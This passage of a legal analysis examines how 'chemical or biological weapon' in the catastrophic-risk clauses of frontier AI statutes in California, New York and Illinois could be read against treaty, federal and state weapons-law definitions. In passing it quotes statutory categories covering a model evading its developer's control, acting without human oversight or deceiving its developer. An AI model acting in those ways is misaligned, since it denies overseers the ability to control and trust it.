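# How frontier AI statutes relate to weapons-law definitions of biological and chemical weapons

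## The weapons clause in frontier AI statutes

Frontier AI statutes are state laws that put duties of planning, disclosure and reporting on the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it rewrote along Californian lines in March 2026, and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. Each law turns on the term "catastrophic risk", and the first event on each law's list of what makes a risk catastrophic is a model giving "expert-level assistance" with "the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon". (The usual abbreviation for the four adjectives is CBRN.)

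None of the three laws defines chemical or biological weapons. Treaties, federal law and state criminal codes do, each somewhat differently, so what the "weapons clause" covers depends on whether a reader uses one of those definitions or everyday English.

### The wording in the three states

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, includes the weapons clause in its definition of catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion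 or theft.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat that test almost word for word, with the same thresholds. The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later. The bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendment after the Senate vote.

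California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the original RAISE Act had "creation or use" where the current laws have "creation or release." Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions* preserves the original RAISE Act wording. The change could matter in marginal cases, because people normally use a weapon on purpose but can release a gas or a virus by accident.

### What the definitions sections cover

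The definitions sections of the California, New York and Illinois statutes do not define "weapon", either alone or with "chemical", "biological", "radiological" or "nuclear" before it, and they do not define "expert-level" or "cyberattack". California's section has twelve entries. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general outputs and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. "Property" can be tangible or intangible, but under a separate section a loss of equity value does not count as damage to property. New York's section has sixteen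 entries and Illinois's has fifteen, mostly the same as California's.

The gap is more noticeable because the drafters borrowed definitions elsewhere. Illinois takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from its Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act. California's whistleblower provisions take "foundation model" from the main part of SB 53. In all three laws, the item right after the weapons clause covers model conduct that would constitute "the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human had committed it, and so relies on criminal law. A drafter who wanted "weapon" to have the meaning it has in a treaty or a penal code could have referred to that source in a similar way.

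That is a decent but inconclusive argument for the everyday meaning. Drafters also leave a term undefined when they think everybody knows what it means, and someone who works in security policy could easily think that about "chemical weapon".

The legislative history doesn't settle what the weapons wording means. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the last days before passage, lists thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opposition. They include folding a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and adding most of the exclusions described below. None mentions the weapons wording, so the bill's opponents apparently didn't fight over it, which is weak evidence about what anyone took it to mean.

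### The exclusions

All three laws take the same three things out of "catastrophic risk":

- information in a model's output that the public could also find, in much the same form, without using a foundation model;
- anything the federal government lawfully does;
- harm from a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The definition has no exclusion for research, medicine or industry. It leaves out a federal biodefense laboratory that lawfully grows a dangerous pathogen, but has no separate exclusion for a private company or state university that lawfully runs the same experiment.

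The research provisions in the New York and Illinois statutes don't fill the gap, because they cover only research on AI models themselves. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. This protects a computer science department that trains a large model, but not a chemist who asks a commercial model for help. Illinois's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access to a model mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" that model.

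Therefore, only the word "weapon" or another condition in the definition could exclude a vaccine laboratory or a pesticide plant from the weapons clause.

### What depends on the word

These laws regulate what developers write down, publish and report. The meaning of "weapon" determines how much chemistry and biology those documents have to cover. None of the laws prohibits a model from helping with a weapon or bans the release of a model that could.

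The main document is the frontier AI framework, a published set of protocols for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, which every large frontier developer has to write and follow. The framework has to explain how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about models that reach them. A large developer also publishes summaries of its risk assessments before it deploys a new frontier model. By default, it sends the state a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. If "weapon" is read narrowly, a company might assess only nerve agents and plague, but a broad reading would require it to also consider industrial gases and lab-made viruses that nobody intends as weapons.

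A company must follow its own framework, and breaking it is itself a violation. A company whose framework defines "chemical weapon" more broadly than the statute requires can therefore be penalized for not following that definition.

The laws also prohibit frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that denied any catastrophic chemical risk based on a narrow but defensible reading of "weapon" could probably rely on that exception.

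Incident reporting depends only partly on the meaning of "weapon". The laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and loss of control that causes death or injury. Neither depends on what counts as a weapon. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. For these two, someone may have to decide what counts as a weapon before the reporting deadline. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

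In California's whistleblower provisions, *Labor Code section 1107* repeats the weapons clause but refers to any "foundation model", so it also covers a frontier developer's smaller models. The next section protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they take information to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but they don't have to be right about the danger. An employee who reasonably believed a planned mass poisoning was a chemical weapons attack would likely stay protected even if a court later preferred a narrower meaning, although the section doesn't address mistakes about the law as opposed to mistakes about the facts. Illinois has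 a similar section, but New York's rewritten article does not.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
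| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028) |

The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, and the state attorney general sues for them. Of the three laws, only California's is in force as of December 2026.

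### Who reads the clause first

The developer has to decide what "weapon" covers when it writes its framework, long before any official sees the result. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check compliance every year from 2028. The state agency receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments. The attorney general may disagree with the developer's reading and sue, and a judge interprets the word only if that happens. New York's office can also make rules to implement the act, and might address the word's meaning there.

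Most frameworks will presumably never lead to a lawsuit, so the reading a company's lawyers and safety staff choose could apply in practice for years, and two companies could choose different readings.

### How the thresholds narrow the clause

The clause excludes many harms however "weapon" is defined. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, so a model that helps one person poison another is not covered. (The original RAISE Act set the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at 100.) The "single incident" condition excludes harm that builds up over many small events, such as sixty unconnected poisonings by sixty users. The model's help must also be expert-level, and the developer's contribution must be material and foreseeable.

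That leaves large-scale harm, which chemicals and pathogens can cause without being weapons. Suppose a model gives an engineer expert advice on a pesticide process, the advice is wrong in a foreseeable way, and the plant leaks a gas that kills two hundred neighbors. This case meets every part of the test except the weapon. Or suppose virologists studying a virus use a model to make it more transmissible, and it escapes. "Creation" and "release" both fit that case fairly well, and whether it meets the test depends entirely on whether the virus was a biological weapon while it was in storage.

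A crop disease could meet the property threshold by destroying more than $1 billion worth of crops without injuring anyone, so it also matters whether "biological weapon" includes agents that attack only plants or animals.

The thresholds measure a risk that the developer has to estimate in advance, before there are any deaths to count. A company that interprets "weapon" narrowly may never run the tests that would have shown how a leak or an escape could happen.

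### How courts interpret an undefined term

American courts, including those of the three states, start from a word's ordinary meaning, which is what a competent speaker would understand it to mean in context. Judges often consult dictionaries and look at the neighboring words. In ordinary English, a "weapon" is something that people make or use to attack or do harm, so purpose is a large part of its meaning. The neighboring words may also matter here, because a reader who sees "chemical" listed with "biological", "radiological" and "nuclear" probably thinks of something grave and military, not a household product such as drain cleaner.

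Courts also read statutes on the same subject together, so a definition in one can inform an undefined word in another (lawyers call this reading them *in pari materia*). This makes a state's own criminal code a better source for a definition than a treaty, because the same legislature wrote both the code and the AI statute. Whether the two laws share a subject is debatable. A crime of possessing a biological weapon and a duty to plan for AI-assisted biological weapons arguably address the same attack. But a definition written for a crime punishable by prison may be a poor fit for a law that requires companies to publish documents.

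Under a third rule, a technical term with an established meaning in a trade, a science or the law keeps that meaning when a statute on the subject uses it. Arms control lawyers have used "chemical weapon" and "biological weapon" in defined senses for decades, so there is a serious case that the phrase in SB 53 has those meanings. The act supports this reading slightly, because it requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". But that requirement concerns risk management, and it would be a stretch to use it to define the act's terms.

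California's act adds its own instruction that courts construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. The legislature stated those purposes in its findings, which describe risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give "biological attacks" as an example. A liberal reading based on the word "attacks" would cover hostile use of an unusual agent more easily than a laboratory accident. New York's parallel finding mentions catastrophic risks but gives no examples, so it lacks even this limited guidance.

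### Two readings

These rules leave a court two main ways to decide what counts as a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can apply the ordinary meaning, asking whether a competent speaker would call the thing in question such a weapon, or it can borrow a definition from a treaty, the federal criminal code or a state penal code.

The ordinary meaning is the natural default, and it doesn't require explaining why a legislature would rely on a text it never mentioned. But it is vague in just the cases where a developer wants a rule. Competent speakers will disagree about whether a flask of nerve agent becomes a weapon when someone makes it, plans to use it, or puts it into a device, and a safety team writing a test plan has to choose.

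A borrowed definition is more exact, but the available definitions conflict, so someone has to choose among them. If each court used its own state's criminal code, the same clause could mean three different things in California, New York and Illinois. Exceptions are a second difficulty. Weapons definitions are often very broad but exempt peaceful purposes. If a court borrowed the definition without the exemption, the clause would cover ordinary laboratories, since the frontier AI statutes have no exemption for them. If it borrowed the exemption too, it would in effect add a fourth exclusion to the three the legislature wrote.

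Few people would call a nerve agent a weapon when a university laboratory makes a small amount of it to test an antidote. A frontier AI statute that borrows its definition from weapons law counts the agent as a weapon unless that definition has a research exception, which may depend on how much of the agent the laboratory has.

### The federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, copies the structure of the state test but changes the weapons clause in three places. It replaces "creation or release" with "development or release", adds a "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons, and replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". Under the last change, even elementary help would count if nobody could find it elsewhere.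 The bill defines twenty-two terms, including artificial intelligence, whose definition it takes from a 2020 federal act, but it does not define "weapon" or "cyber weapon".

The addition of cyber weapons also affects the ordinary meaning of the whole phrase. A cyber weapon is code, and if code can be a weapon in this sentence, it is harder to argue that a chemical or biological weapon must include hardware such as a shell or sprayer.

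The wording of the weapons clause would matter more in the federal bill than in the state statutes. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. Courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in criminal provisions in the defendant's favor, so they might read the federal clause more narrowly than a state clause with nearly the same words.

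A month earlier, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio had offered the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give companies an antitrust defense when they share information, or agree to delay a model, to reduce certain AI security risks. One of those risks is that AI could "substantially facilitate" the "development or deployment" of a CBRN or "offensive cyber weapon". The amendment sets no casualty threshold, and its definitions again omit "weapon". A broad meaning of the word would give companies more room to cooperate without antitrust liability, whereas under the state laws it gives developers more to assess and report.

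The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had not become law by the start of December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. The version he and Trahan introduced would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. Other federal attempts to override state AI laws have relied on an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

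Trahan has since changed course, releasing an outline on November 19 under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The full text of the new version was still unpublished at the end of November, so it was unclear whether its weapons clause would keep the July wording.

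## How treaties and US federal law define biological and chemical weapons

Two treaties supply most of the wording that a court or a company could borrow for the weapons clause. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological and toxin weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical ones. Congress wrote both into federal criminal law, with changes. Under the treaties and these criminal laws, whether a substance is a weapon depends mostly on why somebody has it and how much they have. Inspectors and prosecutors can apply that test reasonably well, but it is awkward for a law about AI models, because a developer assesses a model before anyone has used it to make anything.

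### Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 states parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty has only 15 articles and no list of definitions, so readers must infer its scope from Article I. In that article, as reprinted by National Academies Press, each state promises "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" certain agents and toxins, or certain equipment for delivering them.

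The ban in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers "microbial or other biological agents" and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies whether a plant or a chemist made the toxin. Article I doesn't define "agent" or "toxin", but federal law defines both at length.

Article I bans only agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Type and quantity are separate questions. A hospital laboratory might have a good reason to keep a few vials of a common gut bacterium, but not a tank of it, and no good reason to keep any smallpox. The "and" leaves some doubt about whether an agent must lack justification on both counts to be banned. The natural reading is that either is enough, since the treaty is meant to prohibit things like a tank of bacteria with no peaceful use.

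The permitted purposes are "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful". Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do, and protective work includes masks and detectors. "Other peaceful purposes" is open-ended and presumably includes medicine, farming and most academic research, though the article doesn't mention research. The test is whether the holding is justified, which is more objective than what the holder intends, so a government can't justify a stockpile just by announcing a peaceful aim for it.

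The second part of Article I bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to spread these agents or toxins in war or for other hostile purposes. The article uses the word "weapons" only here, where it refers to hardware. A drafter who borrowed the term and read it very literally could conclude that a flask of plague bacteria is a banned agent but not a "weapon". The preamble weighs against that reading, because it describes the treaty's aim as excluding the possibility of agents and toxins "being used as weapons". Under either reading, a state breaches Article I by keeping an agent without justification, even if it has no means of delivering it.

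States have also disagreed about which equipment the ban covers. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a US objection to a reservation that would have let one state decide this for itself. In the US view, the ban covers items whose design shows that they could have no other use or that they were intended to be capable of the banned use. The ICRC comments that few items would meet those criteria. A crop sprayer, for example, can spread pesticide or bacteria.

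### Article II(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC does have a definition. In the text published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty's inspections), "chemical weapons" means any of three things, "together or separately":

- toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for permitted purposes and held in types and quantities that fit those purposes;
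- munitions and devices specifically designed to cause death or other harm by releasing such chemicals;
- equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with those munitions and devices.

The treaty counts a substance as a "toxic chemical" if its "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, injure them permanently or incapacitate them for a time. The definition excludes explosives, which kill by blast, and chemicals that harm only plants. It is otherwise very broad because it sets no minimum toxicity. A "precursor" is, roughly, an ingredient that reacts at some stage in making a toxic chemical.

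Because the treaty's definition applies to its components "together or separately", a chemical stored in one building and an empty shell stored in another can each be a chemical weapon. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* says the common picture of a toxic chemical inside a bomb or artillery shell covers only a small portion of what the treaty bans. This is useful evidence about ordinary meaning, since the OPCW knows the technical definition best and concedes that people generally have something narrower in mind.

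The treaty then lists four groups of "purposes not prohibited":

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that are unconnected with the use of chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare (a toxic rocket fuel would qualify);
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

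The definition does not list prohibited purposes. Murder, extortion and terrorism are outside the four groups of permitted purposes, so a chemical held for any of them meets the definition even if no army is involved.

People who accept this text still disagree about what it covers. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that every riot control agent, such as tear gas, also meets the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical, and so is a weapon unless intended for a permitted purpose. A 2006 federal law, reprinted in a note in the U.S. Code (2009), states as US policy that riot control agents "are not chemical weapons" and that the President may authorize troops to use them defensively in war to save lives. If a model helped someone flood a locked arena with tear gas and sixty people were seriously injured, the gas would be a chemical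 weapon under Chayes and his colleagues' reading. The policy statement suggests that it isn't one, although Congress was writing about soldiers and a court might not extend the statement to a criminal.

### The general purpose criterion

Both treaties use what arms control lawyers call the general purpose criterion. An agent or chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

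Under the CWC, whether nitrogen mustard is a chemical weapon depends on its intended use and the amount. The OPCW names it as a blister agent, and doctors have used one form of it, mechlorethamine, against lymphoma since the 1940s. Suppose a drug company has a flask containing 100 grams, which it will divide into thousands of doses. The flask isn't a chemical weapon, because the purpose is medical and the amount fits it. If a technician steals the flask, intending to release the contents in a crowded building, it becomes a chemical weapon, even though the contents haven't changed and the technician has no device to spread them.

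Suppose the flask goes instead to a doctor who has a single lymphoma patient and honestly wants to treat her. The purpose is still medical, but one patient doesn't need thousands of doses, so on the wording alone the flask is a chemical weapon, though few people would call it that in conversation. The quantity condition exists mainly to catch holders who lie about their purpose, but it can also catch an honest holder who has far too much.

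*Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on The Trench, a website about chemical disarmament, explains how diplomats ran into problems with the simpler approach of listing banned substances after the First World War. A subcommittee at the Washington Naval Conference reported in January 1922 that nobody could supervise research that might discover new war gases. It also found that restricting the manufacture of any particular gas was impossible because peacetime industry used several of the existing ones so heavily. Some delegates thought limits on quantity might work, but most did not, and the conference settled for a ban on using gas in war. Experts at the League of Nations later developed the principles behind the criterion, which first appeared in full in a draft disarmament treaty of 1932–1934.

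The same two problems still explain the choice. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that most toxic chemicals have peaceful uses, and that the CWC's drafters wanted to cover chemicals that nobody had developed yet. A closed list that included chlorine would outlaw a large part of the chemical industry and much water treatment, but leaving chlorine out would let an attacker use the gas without breaking the treaty. Any closed list would also omit poisons that chemists invent later.

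The CWC has three lists, called schedules, that identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. The OPCW (2019) edition repeats the treaty's warning that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty, lists the criteria for selecting the chemicals as toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare and commercial utility. Export controls also depend on lists. Léval (2011) describes how regimes such as the Australia Group combine a public list of sensitive goods with a flexible list of suspicious countries.

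The one advantage of lists is that a company can check them in advance without knowing what anyone intends. An AI developer that based its tests on the schedules would have a clear and manageable program, but it would miss chlorine, which is not on any of them.

### Biological weapons in federal criminal law

Treaties bind governments, so a state that wants to punish individuals has to pass its own law. That law can copy the treaty definitions unchanged, as a draft convention in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) proposed, but Congress changed them for US law.

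The U.S. Congress implemented the BWC in the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990), which created section 175 of title 18, the federal criminal code. Subsection (a) of the current version, the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire, retain or possess "any biological agent, toxin, or delivery system for use as a weapon". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

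Congress broadened the meaning of "for use as a weapon" in 2001. Under the 1990 act, the phrase "does not include" holding an agent for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes, so a prosecutor had to show that the defendant meant to use the agent as a weapon in the usual sense. Under the 2001 wording, the phrase "includes" holding an agent for anything "other than" a peaceful purpose. The current definition therefore appears to cover someone who grows anthrax to plant in a colleague's freezer and get him fired, which is hardly a peaceful purpose, even though most people wouldn't call it using anthrax as a weapon.

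In 2001, Congress also added "bona fide research" to the permitted purposes but left out a comma, so the text read "protective bona fide research". Readers could have taken this to permit research only into defenses. A 2002 amendment added the comma.

Subsection (b), also added in 2001, is closer to Article I. It sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for knowingly possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system "of a type or in a quantity" that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify under the circumstances. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove any plan to use it. An unjustified type or an unjustified quantity is enough, whereas the treaty's "and" leaves doubt about whether both are required. Unlike Article I, the subsection exempts an agent or toxin in its natural environment that nobody has cultivated, collected or extracted, such as anthrax spores in a farmer's soil.

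The 1990 act originally applied the type-and-quantity test only to seizures and injunctions. Under the provisions now in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the government can get a warrant to seize an agent that has "no apparent justification" for peaceful purposes. The owner can defeat the forfeiture by proving a peaceful purpose and a reasonable type and quantity. The same chapter defines "delivery system" to include any vector, meaning an organism or molecule that can carry an agent to a host. A mosquito can therefore be a delivery system, which goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of "equipment", the word used in the treaty.

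In addition to using the general purpose criterion, Congress banned making or possessing the smallpox virus except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services (section 175c of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). A scientist without that authority can't use a peaceful purpose as a defense.

### Chemical weapons in federal criminal law

Section 229, which Congress enacted in 1998, makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon, or to help anyone do so "in any way". If someone dies as a result, the penalty is death or life imprisonment. The definitions are in section 229F. In U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011), "chemical weapon" has the treaty's three parts in almost the same words, including "together or separately", and "toxic chemical" has the treaty's meaning. (The Supreme Court has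 since read section 229 more narrowly than its wording, in the poisoning case *Bond v. United States*.)

Federal law differs from the Chemical Weapons Convention in its exemptions, which make the federal ban narrower than a copy of Article II(1) would be. Section 229C allows individual self-defense devices such as pepper spray, which the treaty never mentions. The law enforcement exemption includes "imposition of capital punishment", so drugs for lethal injection are not chemical weapons. The government and people it authorizes may hold a chemical weapon until it is destroyed, and so may an otherwise innocent person who seizes one in an emergency.

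The military exemption in section 229F is narrower than the treaty's in that it covers only a military purpose "of the United States", so a foreign army or a private militia can't claim it. But it is wider in that the purpose must either be unconnected with the use of a chemical weapon *or* not depend on toxic properties, while the treaty requires both. The civil half of the implementing law, also in the U.S. Code, uses "and", which suggests that the "or" is a drafting slip. Congress hasn't corrected it, and according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the section's last amendment, in 2006, only updated a cross-reference about ships.

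None of this military wording is likely to matter to a private AI user. The wording on peaceful purposes matters much more, and it is about as broad in the federal text as in the treaty. The federal text covers "any peaceful purpose" related to industry, agriculture, research, medicine, pharmaceuticals "or other activity".

### Weapons of mass destruction

Section 2332a, which has its own definition in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, punishes people who use a "weapon of mass destruction" without lawful authority, or who threaten, attempt or conspire to. It doesn't punish possession alone. The term covers:

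- any "destructive device", a category from firearms law that includes ordinary bombs and grenades;
- any weapon "designed or intended" to cause death or serious bodily injury through toxic or poisonous chemicals or their precursors;
- any weapon "involving a biological agent, toxin, or vector";
- any weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life.

Borrowing this definition wouldn't help a court decide what counts as a weapon under the frontier AI statutes, even though its last three items look like the list in those statutes. Each of the three begins with "any weapon", and the section doesn't define "weapon". The chemical item, for example, covers a flask of nitrogen mustard only if the flask is a weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure with toxic chemicals, so the court would still need the ordinary meaning of "weapon" to classify the flask.

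The section's phrase "designed or intended" means that a chemical weapon's purpose can come from the person who uses it rather than from its design. The weapon must be meant to cause death or serious bodily injury, whereas the CWC also covers temporary incapacitation. The section has no exemption for research or medicine, presumably because Congress assumed, as a reader of SB 53 would, that the word "weapon" already excludes them.

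The section's history supports a broad reading of what the weapon can contain. Congress replaced the original term "poison gas" with the current chemical wording in 1996, and "disease organism" with biological agents, toxins and vectors in 2002. From 1998 to 2004, the offense excluded chemical weapons as defined in section 229F. Congress then removed the exclusion, so the same attack can now fall under both sections.

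| Instrument | What counts | Role of purpose | Need for a device | Exemptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BWC, Article I | Biological agents, toxins and delivery equipment | An agent or toxin needs a peaceful justification that fits its type and quantity | No | Prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes |
| CWC, Article II(1) | Toxic chemicals, precursors, munitions, devices and related equipment | A chemical is a weapon unless its purpose is permitted and its type and quantity fit | No | Peaceful, protective, unrelated military and law enforcement purposes |
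| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Biological agents, toxins and delivery systems, including vectors | (a) any purpose that isn't peaceful; (b) a type or quantity without reasonable justification | No | As in the BWC, plus bona fide research; under (b), agents and toxins still in nature |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 and 229F | As in the CWC | As in the CWC | No | As in the CWC, but US military only; also self-defense sprays, executions and authorized holders |
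| 18 U.S.C. 2332a | Chemical, biological and radiation "weapons", and ordinary destructive devices | Part of the meaning of "weapon"; chemical weapons need a design or intent to kill or seriously injure | Unclear, because "weapon" is undefined | Lawful authority |

### Assessing purpose before use

All these laws apply to someone who has a substance or is trying to get it. An inspector or a jury can look for evidence of that person's purpose and of the quantity of the substance. A developer testing an unreleased model has no purpose or quantity to examine. Suppose the developer finds that the model can explain why a batch of nitrogen mustard, which can be used as a medicine or a weapon, came out impure. The explanation is the same for a drug company and for someone making a weapon, so testing cannot show which of them the model has helped.

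The word "creation" in the weapons clause makes this problem worse. Under the CWC, a chemical that already exists can become a weapon if only its holder's purpose changes. Suppose a model gave the drug company expert help in making the nitrogen mustard, and the technician stole it a year later. The model helped create something that became a weapon, but it is hard to say whether it helped with "the creation of a chemical weapon". The treaty's drafters had no reason to answer that question, because their ban also covers acquiring and retaining chemical weapons.

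The federal crimes avoid part of the problem by requiring knowledge. Section 229 applies to anyone who helps "in any way", but only if they do it knowingly, so a chemistry teacher isn't responsible for what a former student does with the lessons. The frontier AI statutes have no knowledge requirement for the model's help and require only that the risk be foreseeable and material.

A developer can apply the CWC definition in a risk assessment without knowing who the real users will be, because the assessment is about hypothetical events and can assume a user with a hostile purpose. The developer imagines a person who wants to kill many people with a chemical, asks how far the model would help, and applies the definition to what that person would make. The statute's casualty or damage threshold also helps with the quantity, because only an attack large enough to reach it counts.

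The reply seems right for deliberate attacks, and it is as necessary under the ordinary meaning of "weapon" as under the treaties, since purpose is a large part of what the word means in English. But the general purpose criterion keeps ordinary chemistry out of the treaty by making the definition depend on why people have the chemicals, and once the developer assumes a malicious user, that test no longer separates weapons from other chemicals. Chlorine, pesticides and industrial solvents all meet the test, because each is a toxic chemical that somebody could hold for a hostile purpose. The developer then has to narrow its work with the statute's other conditions, such as expert-level assistance and the exclusion for public information, and with an estimate of how likely such a user is.

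Assuming a malicious user also doesn't address accidents. In the pesticide leak described earlier, the plant's purpose was industrial. If the amount of gas on site fitted that purpose, the gas was not a chemical weapon under the CWC or section 229F, regardless of how many neighbors it killed. A company that borrowed either definition could therefore leave such leaks out of its weapons assessment. If the plant stored far more gas than it could ever use, the gas would fail the quantity condition and would arguably be a chemical weapon, even with no attacker. A developer's duties would then depend on a customer's stock levels, which would be strange.

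Once people are using the model, a company that monitors conversations could borrow the approach of the federal seizure provisions and treat a request as suspicious when the type or amount of material has no apparent justification for the work the user describes. For example, a request for help producing a toxic chemical by the ton would be suspicious if the user claimed to run a small teaching laboratory, even if nobody yet knew the user's real purpose.

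The treaty and federal definitions fit best after a release, when there is a person whose purpose investigators can try to establish. Even then, investigators may not establish it in time. If a gas release at a warehouse kills sixty people, possibly including the tenant, and an AI company learns that the tenant had been using its model, the company may have only a few days to decide whether to report. Under the CWC definition, whether the gas was a chemical weapon depends on what the tenant wanted it for.

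## State criminal codes in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois all have criminal laws on chemical and biological attacks, and a state judge might consult those laws before a treaty. California's code combines lists of agents with a test of whether somebody has prepared them for spreading. New York's counts nearly every cultivated germ and every poison as a weapon, whoever has it. Illinois punishes people who hold or release deadly substances, but its terrorism article doesn't define a chemical or biological weapon. The states' AI laws share one weapons clause, but it would cover different things in each state if courts borrowed definitions from their own criminal codes.

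### California Penal Code 11417

Section 11417, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines "weapon of mass destruction" but not "chemical weapon" or "biological weapon". The term includes chemical warfare agents, "weaponized" biological agents, "restricted biological agents", nuclear and radiological agents, and "the intentional release of industrial agents as a weapon".

The section's list of chemical warfare agents includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, choking agents such as phosgene, blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide, and blister agents such as mustard gas. The list is open-ended and also covers "any analog" of these agents, but the section doesn't specify how similar an analog has to be.

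A chemical agent also has to be "weaponized", which the section defines in two ways that don't quite match. "Weaponization" is the deliberate processing, preparation, packaging or synthesis of a substance for use as a weapon, so making sarin in order to kill people would be enough. But "weaponized agents" are agents prepared for dissemination by "explosive, thermal, pneumatic, or mechanical means", so sarin in a sealed jar doesn't count until somebody prepares it for a bomb or a sprayer. The narrower reading is more natural because the definition of chemical warfare agents uses the phrase "weaponized agents".

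California treats restricted biological agents as weapons of mass destruction even if they haven't been weaponized. Section 11417 doesn't list these agents, but section 11419 does, and its list includes the bacterium that causes plague.

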